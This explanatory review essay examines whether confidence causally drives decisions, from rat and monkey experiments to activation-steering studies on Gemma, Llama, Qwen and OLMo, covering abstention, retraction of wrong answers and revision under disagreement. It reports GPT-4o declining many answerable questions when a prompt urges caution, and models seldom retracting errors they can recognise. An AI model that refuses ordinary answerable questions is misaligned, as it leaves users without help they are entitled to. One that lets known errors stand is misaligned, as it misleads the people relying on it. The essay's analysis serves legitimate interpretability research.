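*Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender et al., 2018) separated confidence from accuracy, which usually rise and fall together. Some decisions were hard because the evidence was weak, and others because it was more variable. People were equally accurate on both kinds, but when the evidence was variable they were less confident and more often asked for further information before answering. The experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 found the same result.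 Variable evidence might still lead people to seek more information for reasons unrelated to confidence.

The matching is also hard to get right. In a follow-up study, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) recorded volunteers' brain activity as they judged whether eight coloured shapes were redder or bluer on average. This time the two conditions differed slightly in accuracy but not significantly in confidence. The researchers also trained a classifier on the brain recordings to tell high from low confidence, using trials where people couldn't ask for more information. When applied to trials where people could ask, the classifier predicted whether they would. This is still a correlation, but the researchers found the signal without using the behaviour they were trying to predict, as the last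 condition in the list above requires.

Direct interventions on the brain can change confidence and choice together. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of brain stimulation, describes an experiment in which monkeys could either report the direction of moving dots or take a small, certain reward. Stimulating motion-sensitive cells biased the monkeys' choices and changed their confidence much as a change in the dots' motion would have. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that suppressing activity in the same area also biased both choices and confidence. These results fit a first-order account, in which choice and confidence draw on the same evidence. They can't isolate an effect of confidence, because the interventions changed the choices too.

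Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) came closer with an experiment on rats, reported in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. They trained the rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. A correct choice earned water after an unpredictable delay, and a wrong one earned nothing. The rats could give up and start again at any time, so how long they waited indicated how sure they were. On some correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to measure how long the rats would wait before giving up.

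They worked out how long an ideal rat should wait:

$$t = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \cdot \frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

*C* is confidence, τ describes the spread of the delays (1.5 seconds here), and κ is the rate of reward the rat could expect by moving on. A rise in confidence from 75% to 90% triples the odds of being right, which adds about 1.6 seconds to the predicted wait. The rats' waiting times matched the model's main predictions.

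Researchers had earlier recorded cells in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, whose activity tracked confidence. Lak and colleagues silenced the region with a drug in four rats. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but how long they waited predicted much less well whether they were right. They waited less than before after correct choices and longer after errors, so a general loss of patience can't explain the result. In three other rats the drug missed the target region, and neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting changed.

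This experiment disrupts the link between confidence and waiting without changing the answer or simply shifting the response in one direction. But it does not raise or lower confidence by degrees, and Lak and colleagues leave open whether the region computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere.

Lak and colleagues measured waiting time partly because they distrusted tests in which an animal can opt out for a small, safe reward. An animal may opt out because it is inattentive or unmotivated, without estimating its chance of being right. When other researchers silenced the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, monkeys opted out more often but judged the stimuli as accurately as before. Lak and colleagues point out that the monkeys might have become less willing to take risks. Similarly, a language model that declines more questions after steering might have become less willing to risk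 a wrong answer, with no change in its confidence.

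## Interventions on confidence when a model may decline to answer

In their 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence drives a model's decision to decline a question, and they present the results as the causal complement to the correlation between confidence and changes of mind. The study has four phases, all using four-option versions of SimpleQA's factual questions:

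1. The model has to pick one of the four options. This gives its log-probability confidence when nothing in the prompt mentions declining.
2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, which is to decline.
3. The researchers repeat the second phase while steering the model's activations.
4. The prompt tells the model to decline whenever its confidence is below a stated percentage.

GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 questions in each phase except the third. The team steered only Gemma, on 500 of the questions. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but dropped it because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results therefore apply to models that decline fairly often when a prompt gives them the option.

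### Declining without a stated threshold

The second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It also included an instruction to choose "5" if the model didn't see a clearly correct answer, since it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Implicit threshold |
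|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

The fourth column comes from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text reports slightly higher accuracies for Gemma and Qwen than those shares give.

The implicit threshold is the first-phase confidence at which a fitted S-shaped curve gives a 50% chance of declining to answer. In GPT-4o, that chance falls gradually around the threshold, by about 12 percentage points for each extra ten points of confidence.

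GPT-4o's reported threshold of 77% is uncertain because it doesn't match the published coefficients. Kumaran and colleagues say it comes from the regression on confidence alone, but that regression's coefficients, 2.746 for the constant and −4.871 for confidence, give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The regression with all the predictors gives a figure near 77% if one sets difficulty and the Wikipedia score to their averages and the terms for the question's wording to zero. Gemma 3 12B also had a switching threshold of 77% in the latitude study, but that was a different model making a different decision, and the match is a coincidence.

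The threshold also depends on the prompt. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) showed GPT-4o its own answers to questions of the same kind and asked it whether to give them to a user or abstain. GPT-4o abstained 72% of the time when the prompt urged caution in similar words, and 35% of the time without those words.

### How well confidence predicts declining

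When the predictors of GPT-4o's decisions were put on a common scale, confidence had a coefficient of 0.99, about ten times the coefficients for difficulty, the Wikipedia score and the strongest of the wording terms, which were each about 0.1.

That ratio depends as much on how weak the other predictors were as on how strong confidence was. Confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106. This statistic measures how much a predictor improves on a formula that gives every question the same chance of a refusal, and it is usually lower than an ordinary R². Even so, the improvement is modest. Adding confidence raises the probability that the formula gives to GPT-4o's actual decision on a typical question (the geometric mean) from 50.4% to 54.2%.

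If GPT-4o had declined exactly the 57% of questions on which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest should have been roughly 82%, but its actual accuracy on the questions it answered was 69%. The 82% estimate is based on how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.75) and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o was more likely to decline when its confidence was low, but it was far from applying a clean cut-off to the confidence that the team measured.

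### Telling the model when to decline

In the fourth phase, the team prompted the model to choose an answer, rate the chance that it was right from 0 to 100 without writing the rating down, and give the answer only if the rating was above a threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The team varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

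A model that followed this instruction perfectly, and whose internal rating matched its calibrated log-probability confidence, would be on the point of declining when its confidence equalled the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues described each model's actual behaviour by fitting the threshold *T* at which it was equally likely to answer or decline:

$$T = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times \text{confidence}$$

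For the perfect model, the shift is 0 and the scale is 1. A scale above 1 means the model gives its own confidence more weight than the instructed threshold.

| Model | Scale | Shift | *T* at 80% confidence | Pseudo-R², threshold only | Pseudo-R², confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 0.092 | 0.128 |
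| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 0.342 | 0.368 |

The models differed greatly. GPT-4o was very cautious. When told to decline if its confidence was below 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer even with 80% confidence. It also followed the instruction loosely. The fitted curve implies that, with 65% confidence in an answer, it declined about 35% of the time at a threshold of 0%, where it should always have answered, and 93% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's decisions depended mostly on the threshold in the prompt, and taking its confidence into account made them only a little easier to predict.

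The figure of 76%, which makes DeepSeek look close to ideal, leaves out the regression's term for question difficulty. If that term uses the same 0-to-1 score as the second-phase regressions, including it for a question of average difficulty raises the figure to about 96%. DeepSeek would then be answering much too readily, although Kumaran and colleagues call it essentially well calibrated. The same correction raises Gemma's figure from 54% to about 62%.

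Gemma's results also depend on a favourable prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and chose the one with which Gemma declined most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at that threshold with 13 of the 20, so the chosen prompt wasn't an isolated case. But choosing a prompt this way exaggerates how strongly the threshold affects Gemma in general. It should affect the estimated effect of confidence less, because the team didn't use that estimate to choose the prompt.

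The researchers set the thresholds, so this phase shows that the instruction causes models to decline more or less often. They didn't set the model's confidence, so the evidence about its role in this phase is correlational. The fitted equation adds an effect of the threshold to an effect of confidence. It would fit just as well if the model never compared its confidence with the threshold, but declined more often when the prompt contained a larger number and, separately, when it was uncertain of the answer.

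In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's decisions to decline correlated at −0.69 with its first-phase confidence and at 0.63 with the instructed threshold. When the researchers replaced first-phase confidence with the model's fourth-phase confidence in its best answer, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. They concluded that confidence measured while the model can decline already reflects its decision about whether to decline. They therefore used first-phase confidence to predict behaviour in the second and fourth phases.

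### How the researchers built the steering direction

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues needed a direction in Gemma's activations that corresponded to confidence. They gave the model a separate set of questions with the second-phase prompt, and recorded its activations at the last token before it answered. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly, so that the direction would not just separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question they computed a margin:

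$$m = \max_i C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

Here *C* is the calibrated probability of each option, and the maximum is over the four real answers. The researchers took 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, balancing both groups so that no answer position dominated. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and declining had 12%. In the low-margin group, the figures were 29% and 27%, so the model had come close to declining.

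The steering direction is the average activation in the high-margin group minus the average in the low-margin group. The team scaled it to 3% of the size of the model's activations at each layer and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2. They then intervened on one layer at a time, adding the scaled direction to raise the model's confidence or subtracting it to lower the model's confidence.

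Gemma declined to answer about 28% of the questions without steering. Steering had a large effect in layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62 layers. Averaged over those layers, the rate of declining was 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, and it changed almost linearly between the two.

The effect of steering is graded and works in both directions, which meets two of the conditions for a convincing causal test. Steering also seems to have left the model's knowledge largely intact. At the strongest high-confidence setting, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right, close to its 55.1% in the first phase, when it had to answer every question. The experiment compared steering with no steering, rather than with random directions of the same size, though a random direction would be unlikely to have such a large and regular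 effect.

### Confidence or an inclination to decline?

The main objection is that a direction built from this margin could represent the model's inclination to decline to answer, as well as or instead of its confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues don't raise it when they describe the method, but it follows from their definition of the margin.

They also report that steering changed confidence. High-confidence steering raised the probability of the best answer and lowered the probability of declining, and the two changes correlated at −0.89. But the five probabilities must sum to 100%, so any increase in the probability of declining must reduce the combined probability of the answers.

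Suppose a question starts at Gemma's unsteered averages, with 37% on the best answer, 38% on the other three combined and 25% on declining. If steering raises the calibrated logit for declining by 1 and changes nothing else, the probability of declining rises to 48% and the probability of the best answer falls to 26%. Confidence drops by 11 points by the team's measure, but the model's preferences among the answers don't change, and the best one still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability.

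A simple check would be to recompute confidence over the four real answers alone and see whether steering changes it. Kumaran and colleagues made that adjustment when they compared confidence in the first two phases, but their steering analysis uses the probabilities of all five options. Their finding from the fourth phase makes the problem more serious, because if confidence measured while the model can decline already reflects the decision, so do the second-phase probabilities they used to build the steering direction.

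Gemma's activations also appear to contain information about declining that neither confidence measure captures. Kumaran and colleagues used activations from the first phase, just before the model answered, to predict which questions it would decline in the second. After they removed what log-probability confidence and stated confidence could explain, the AUROC was still 0.77. Accounting for the full spread of probability over the four answers lowered it only to 0.75, as did accounting for the difficulty, wording and Wikipedia scores. The remaining signal could be a richer form of confidence or something else that makes the model cautious, and they do not determine which.

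### What the mediation analysis can show

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to ask how steering changed Gemma's decisions. They estimated that 67% of the effect passed through confidence and 26% through a change in policy, meaning the rule that turns confidence into a decision. These figures look like an answer to the objection, but the definition of the confidence mediator prevents them from being one:

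$$M_1 = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{decline}}$$

Each Δ is the change from the same question without steering. The mediator is therefore the change in the margin *m*.

Gemma used greedy decoding in this experiment, so it always gave its most probable option. It declined whenever declining was more probable than every answer, that is, whenever the margin was below zero. The margin after steering is the margin before steering plus *M*₁, so the starting margin and *M*₁ together determine whether the model declines. The mediator *M*₁ is therefore close to being the decision itself, measured on a continuous scale.

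Any intervention that changed how often Gemma declined would have had to do so by changing *M*₁. In the worked example, where steering only made declining more attractive, *M*₁ would fall by 34 points and the analysis would count this as a loss of confidence. The analysis was therefore almost certain to attribute a large share of the effect to the confidence path. That share was presumably 67% rather than nearly 100% because the regression omits each question's starting margin and attributes part of the effect on the same decisions to the second mediator.

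The policy mediator has a similar weakness. To construct it, the team fitted two curves relating confidence to declining, one with steering and one without, and took the difference between them at each question's level of confidence. Both curves are fitted to the decisions that the mediation analysis is supposed to explain. Confidence here is the second-phase probability of the best answer, which falls whenever declining becomes more attractive, so the analysis could attribute some of policy's effect to confidence.

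The two shares add up to 93% of the total effect, but the estimated direct effect of steering, after accounting for both mediators, was −0.32 against a total of −0.82, or another 39%. Effects in a logistic regression needn't add up exactly, so the shares are hard to interpret as portions of a whole. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the direct effect, −0.24 to −0.09, doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

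A hidden common cause of confidence and declining could also distort the shares. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), such causes are often the main threat to a mediation analysis, even in randomised trials. Kumaran and colleagues tested question difficulty as one candidate, because steering might change confidence more on easy questions, which the model also declines less often. The share passing through confidence was 71% when they controlled for difficulty using GPT-4o's accuracy on each question, and 70.5% when they used Gemma's own accuracy. Difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. An inclination to decline would be much harder to control for, because it directly helps determine the mediator, confidence.

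### Two replies to the objection

The study's best evidence against this objection comes from the two groups used to build the direction. The high-margin group gave the best answer a probability of 64%, against 29% in the other group. Raising only that answer's logit enough to produce this difference would also have cut the probability of declining from 27% to about 14%, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, and the actual figure was 12%. If the groups had differed only in their inclination to decline, the fall from 27% to 12% would have raised the best answer's probability to just 35%.

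Nearly all of the difference between the groups' average outputs is in support for the answer, and neither group contains questions that the model declined. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it makes it hard to argue that the direction only controls whether the model declines. It can't show which part of the direction affects the decision, because two sets of activations can differ in many ways and a small part of the difference might have most of the effect.

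The other reply is to build the direction before the model is told that it may abstain. Kumaran did this in the follow-up study with Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model. The model first answered a question, then in a later prompt chose between committing to that answer and abstaining. Kumaran built the directions from activations just after the answer, using a prompt that did not mention abstaining. One direction separated the 100 answers with the highest log-probability confidence from the 100 with the lowest, and another did the same for stated confidence.

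The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). Kumaran removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, then added what was left at the end of the later prompt, where the model makes its decision. Both directions changed how often the model abstained on 200 questions not used to build them. Lowering confidence along the direction based on stated confidence clearly raised abstention. Raising confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. The steering was stronger than in the first study, at 12% of the size of the activations instead of at most 6%.

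This is an improvement, because Kumaran chose the questions by confidence rather than by how close the model came to abstaining. But the same study found that the model is already inclined to commit or abstain before it receives the second prompt. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. In Gemma 3 27B, too, the activations carried far more information about the later decision than about correctness.

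A direction built from confidence at that point could therefore still include some of the inclination to abstain. Removing the overlap between stated and log-probability confidence doesn't remove either one's overlap with that inclination. One could test this by also removing the direction that predicts the decision and checking whether what remains still changes abstention.

The steering results are good evidence that an internal state related to confidence helps control whether these two Gemma models decline to answer, but weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of the chance of being right. The follow-up makes it less likely that the first result came only from how the team built the steering direction, but neither experiment changes confidence while holding the inclination to decline fixed.

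### From declining an answer to changing it

Confidence could drive abstention without driving changes of mind. Abstention depends on how the model's best answer compares with declining, while a change of mind depends on how that answer compares with another answer. In the worked example, the intervention nearly doubled the probability of declining but left the best answer's lead over the other answers unchanged, so it would not have changed which answer the model preferred.

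With more than two options, a model can also be more confident in its answer to one question than to another, yet have a smaller lead over the nearest rival. Suppose a model gives 40% to its chosen answer and 20% to each of the other three on one question. On a second question, it gives 48% to its answer, 46% to a rival and 3% to each of the other two. If it declined when its confidence was low, it would be more likely to decline the first question. But a slight push would be enough to change its answer to the second, while changing its answer to the first would take a larger one, because that answer is twice as probable as any other.

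The abstention study also lacked the strongest influences in the latitude study, since Gemma was shown no earlier answer or advice during steering. The experiment therefore can't show whether raising confidence would protect an answer against contrary advice. Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, so it would suit a combined test, but Kumaran and colleagues steered it only when it could decline to answer.

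They did find one connection between declining and changing an answer. A model's preferred answer was less stable on the questions it declined. For each question, they checked whether the option that a model chose in the first phase was still its preferred one among the four real answers in the second, even when it went on to decline. In Gemma, the preference stayed the same for 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those it declined. The corresponding figures were 91.7% and 67.4% in DeepSeek, and 90.4% and 76.7% in Qwen. This is again a correlation across questions, and narrow leads among the answers could produce it without any use of confidence.

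## Interventions on belief when a model takes back an answer

Taking back an answer is closer to a change of mind than declining to give one, because the model has already answered. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, in which a model admits that its answer was wrong immediately after giving it, without being prompted. They steered three models towards treating an answer as right or as wrong, and counted how often the models took it back. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

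A model can also retract an answer without preferring another one, so steering its confidence may do more than change how strongly it prefers one answer to another.

### Wrong answers that the model can recognise

Yang and Jia needed errors that the model could recognise, so they used two kinds of question that language models often get wrong. One asks for someone with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a celebrity's parent and asks for the child. Models can often name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when given the mother.

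The researchers sampled answers from each model and then asked the same model about those answers in separate conversations. For example, if the model had named Hillary Clinton, they asked where she was born. They included a wrong answer in the test set only if the model's replies contradicted the original question, which showed that it knew enough to recognise its mistake. They also included correct answers that the model could verify, taking some from reference data because the models produced too few.

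In the test, the model was given a transcript containing the question and the answer, as if it had just written the answer, and continued from there. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified whether the continuation was a retraction, and its labels matched human judgement on 77 of 80 examples.

The models took back few of their wrong answers. On the profession questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, OLMo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. On the celebrity questions, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. The answers they did retract were usually wrong (77% to 99% of retractions). The low retraction rates resemble the choice-supportive bias in the latitude study, where Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer without advice.

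### A belief score from unrelated questions

When a model doesn't point out such an error, it might represent the answer as true while generating text, or it might represent the answer as false without mentioning it. To find out which, Yang and Jia fitted a linear probe at each layer to the activations just after an answer. They trained the probes on 2,400 general-knowledge and science questions, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. The training data contain no retractions.

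On the researchers' test sets, the probes' belief score predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers say the probes could not distinguish the models' correct answers from their wrong ones, but they show the AUROCs only in layer-by-layer plots, without numerical values. The score began to predict retraction reliably in the middle layers. They found the same pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

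Yang and Jia go a little too far in concluding that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it "genuinely" believes it. They trained another probe on Llama 3.1 8B's own right and wrong answers to the profession questions, and it classified 82% of answers correctly. Some of that success may come from features peculiar to these questions, such as how famous the person is, but the activations still seem to contain information that would identify many of the errors and that the belief score mostly doesn't capture. The claim that the model believes its wrong answers therefore holds for one direction in its activations, but perhaps not for everything the network represents.

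### Pushing belief down and up

For the steering experiment, the researchers went back to the general-knowledge and science questions. At each layer they averaged the activations at the last token of the correct answers and subtracted the average for the wrong ones. They then added the resulting vector *v* to the activations *h* for a new answer, or subtracted it:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

The strength α and the layers steered differed between models. Yang and Jia chose them using ten wrong answers, looking for the mildest intervention that worked and still produced natural text. They steered only at the last token of the answer, not while the model generated the text that followed.

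The table gives the share of answers that each model retracted. The column for correct answers is calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Model | Questions | Wrong, no steering | Wrong, belief lowered | Correct, belief lowered | Wrong, belief raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Professions | 26% | 93% | 87% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrities | 15% | 77% | 83% | 2.9% |
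| Qwen 2.5 7B | Professions | 11% | 84% | 82% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Celebrities | 3% | 70% | 84% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Professions | 13% | 76% | 70% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Celebrities | 1.5% | 74% | 77% | 0% |

These effects are very large and run in opposite directions, which damage to the activations alone would be unlikely to produce. But the experiment used only one intervention strength per model in each direction, so it doesn't show whether the effect changes smoothly with strength, as Kumaran and colleagues found for abstention.

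Without steering, Llama took back under 3% of its correct answers to the profession questions. When steering lowered its belief in those answers, it took back 87% of them, even though it could confirm each one when asked separately. The steered belief evidently had more effect than the model's knowledge on whether it took back an answer.

Steering also doesn't help the model find its mistakes, because it pushes belief in the same direction for every answer. To fix this, Yang and Jia used the probe with 82% accuracy to set the direction, lowering belief in answers that the probe classified as wrong and raising belief in the others. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers to the profession questions, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

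### Why the direction comes from outside data

A direction built by comparing retracted answers with kept ones would contain whatever distinguishes the start of a retraction, including its wording. Steering along it might only show that pushing a model to retract makes it retract. A similar objection applies to the first abstention experiment on Gemma.

Yang and Jia built a direction from retractions as a comparison, but it captured a turn of phrase. In the data they used, 18% of Llama's retracted answers continued with a phrase such as "'s son" or "'s teammate", which turns the answer into a different person, compared with 1% of the answers Llama kept. When they steered along this direction, about 57% of the resulting retractions on the profession questions took that form. The direction was also less effective than the belief direction, bringing retraction of wrong answers to 73% on professions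 and 66% on celebrities.

A direction taken from ordinary right and wrong answers can't pick up the wording of retractions. The direction can affect retraction only if something in the network connects how the model represents a wrong answer with whether it takes an answer back, and the causal claim is about this connection.

A weaker form of the objection still applies. In the text that language models learn from, people often correct a wrong answer straight away, so a network might represent a wrong answer partly by preparing to write a correction. When the researchers set the steering strength too high, OLMo often wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding" right after the answer, and when they steered too many of Llama's layers, it consistently wrote "nor". They rejected those settings as unnatural, but weaker steering along the same direction could still make words of denial more likely.

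The results for OLMo are the most concerning. Yang and Jia also tested steering with the word "is" added after the answer, so that the model could no longer begin with a denial. In this test, steering had no effect on OLMo until they raised its strength from 1.5 to 5. They infer that at the original strength, steering had worked on this model mainly by changing the next word.

### From belief to retraction

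The push at the last token of the answer affects whether the model takes the answer back, partly by changing whether it keeps writing. A model that ends its reply after giving a name can't take the name back. Llama stopped there on 74% of the profession questions without the push, on 0.2% with belief lowered, and on 99% with belief raised.

Adding "is" prevents this, and even without steering it raised the share of wrong answers Llama retracted on the profession questions from 26% to 57%. So Llama failed to retract many of these errors because it ended its reply before writing anything that might have exposed them. Early stopping explains the other results less well. On the celebrity questions, adding "is" made almost no difference to Llama's retractions. Qwen and OLMo stopped after the answer on only 0.3% and 6% of the profession questions, so lowering their belief must have worked mostly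 by changing what they wrote.

The other part involves attention, which lets a language model use earlier tokens when processing a later one. Attention weights set how much the model draws on each earlier token, and value vectors hold the information it draws. Lowering belief raised the attention weight on the answer by 0.03 to 0.04 in all three models.

To see whether that mattered, Yang and Jia ran the model without steering and copied in single components from a steered run, a technique called patching. Copying the attention weights that had changed most raised Llama's retraction rate for wrong answers on the profession questions only from 26% to 27%. Copying the value vectors for the last token of the answer raised it to 54%, compared with 93% for full steering. With "is" added, copying the value vectors alone raised the rate from 57% to 98%, the same as full steering.

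The extra attention therefore looks like a by-product, at least when belief is lowered. The behaviour changes because of the information that later tokens pick up about the answer. This fits the idea that the network stores an evaluation of its answer and then uses it. The simple account, in which one option is ahead of another, includes no such evaluation. But patching shows only the route the information takes, not its meaning. The results would look the same if the value vectors carried a signal to start correcting rather than a judgement that the answer is probably wrong.

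### Fine-tuning and arithmetic

If belief governs retraction, training a model to retract its errors might work by making its beliefs more accurate. Yang and Jia tested this by adding "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" to their training examples and fine-tuning the models on them. The share of wrong answers that Llama retracted rose from 26% to 85% on profession questions and from 15% to 90% on celebrity questions. On the profession questions, it also retracted more correct answers, and the share of its retractions that were warranted fell from 90% to 78%.

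The original model's belief direction still affected retraction after this training. Lowering belief made Llama retract every wrong answer in both test sets, and raising it cut the retraction rate to 28% on one and 58% on the other. Steering more layers reduced the 58% to 23%. Wrong answers also had lower belief scores than before the training. Yang and Jia interpret this to mean that the training corrects the model's beliefs and leaves the link from belief to retraction in place.

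The evidence fits that reading, although the trained behaviour is rather different from the original. The model has learned to add a verdict to every answer, which is closer to grading than to noticing a mistake unprompted. The researchers also scored the trained model with probes fitted to the model before training, and report that the training carried over less well to questions unlike the ones used in training.

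They then tried the direction on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They gathered 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each solution. Then they steered at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a download restarts from the beginning after 40% has finished, and Llama had originally counted only the remaining 60%. When steering lowered its belief, Llama still wrote "60%", but then accounted for the restart and used the whole file.

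The paper's main text reports that such retractions led to the correct answer in 20% of cases, but this figure appears to be the difference between two results in the appendix. Llama reached the correct answer on 38% of the problems with belief lowered and on 18% with belief raised. Without steering, it solved none, because the researchers had selected problems that it got wrong. Raising belief in a wrong answer should not have corrected anything, so some of the improvement probably came from disturbing the model's computation, regardless of direction. The difference of 20 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of lowering belief than the 38%, and it measures correct final answers rather than retractions.

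### Belief, uncertainty and the word "confidence"

Yang and Jia treat belief as distinct from uncertainty, and they tested whether uncertainty could predict retraction instead. It did so barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533. This makes their findings hard to combine with the studies of log-probability confidence, in which a model's uncertainty about its first answer did help to predict whether the answer would change.

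The type of question may explain much of the discrepancy. Uncertainty usually means how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Suppose a model knows ten writers born in Oran and gives each a 10% chance. Whichever name it writes will look uncertain, even though the model knows all ten are correct. On another question it may give 80% to a famous name that fits the profession but not the birthplace, so a wrong answer will look confident. In both cases the spread measures how undecided the model is about which name to write, and is a poor guide to whether that name is correct.

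In a multiple-choice question with one correct option, indecision between the options and doubt about the chosen one are much harder to separate. The low AUROCs therefore don't show that log-probability confidence would fail to predict retraction in that format. If the test of uncertainty included the correct answers taken from reference data, they could also have weakened the prediction, because a model might not retract a name that it was unlikely to produce itself.

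The belief score is closer to the ordinary meaning of confidence, because the probe is trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. It predicted correctness poorly on these questions, but a bad estimate can still drive behaviour, as it does in people who are sure of something false. It is less clear that the score works as a probability. The experiments show that large changes to the score have a strong effect, but they don't show that the model treats an answer at 60% differently from one at 80%.

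*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, using four criteria that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling an internal state a belief. The state should track the truth, influence behaviour, be coherent, and work in the same way across subjects. In large models, the states tracked the truth well, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, which matters for the word "confidence" because probability estimates have to be consistent. A model that gives a statement a 70% chance of being true should give its denial 30%.

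How likely a model is to write a name may not match whether it later treats that name as true. Yang and Jia's intervention concerns the later treatment, so without further evidence, their result about belief scores can't be extended to log-probability confidence.

### Retraction and revision under advice

In the retraction experiments, nobody challenges the model with a contrary answer, advice or a question such as "Are you sure?", so the results can't show whether raising belief would make the model keep its answer when someone disputes it. The researchers also steered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though they probed one with 70 billion.

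They deliberately left out reasoning models. Such models often take back a statement with something like "wait, no", but they also explore alternatives to answers that were fine. A retraction during a long chain of reasoning may be part of a habit of checking everything, and would then be weaker evidence about the model's belief in that answer.

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tests something closer to a change of mind under challenge. A model answers a multiple-choice question, reads a summary in which a panel of peers disagrees with it, and answers again. Hu steered the model along an internal direction associated with the correctness of its own answers, to raise or lower its confidence in those answers. Steering changed how often the model revised its answers, but revisions that abandoned a right answer and revisions that fixed a wrong one rose and fell together. At moderate steering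 strengths, the changes in their rates differed by less than five percentage points. Extreme steering prevented harmful revisions, but it also prevented helpful ones.

Hu presents this as a limit on filtering out bad revisions, since a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. It is not evidence against a causal role for belief, because steering adds the same vector whether the answer is right or wrong and so gives no information about which answers to keep. Yang and Jia's experiment also lowered belief regardless of whether the answer was right. With a fixed set of options, however, making a model trust its answer more may again amount to widening that answer's lead over the one its peers prefer.

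## What a model's stated confidence tracks

A model's stated confidence could reflect something other than its estimate of the chance that its answer is right, though people usually read it as that estimate. The internal state behind the rating could also differ from the state that governs what the model does next.

### How a model produces a rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests two hypotheses about when a model forms its stated confidence. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back over the question and answer. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it when prompted.

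A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the tests, the prompt gave the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the instructions for rating the answer, so activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions. If changing those activations changes the rating in a systematic way, they already contained some evaluation of the answer before the instructions appeared.

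Most experiments used Gemma 3 27B, short answers to trivia questions, and the scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers built a steering direction from 25 answers with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest, all of them correct. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, but in later layers (30 to 35), which is consistent with the model storing an evaluation first and retrieving it afterwards. Steering just before the answer or just after the line break had no effect.

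In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other questions, and the confidence ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of the original rating, even though the answer's tokens were still replaced. Restoring them at the next token recovered almost nothing.

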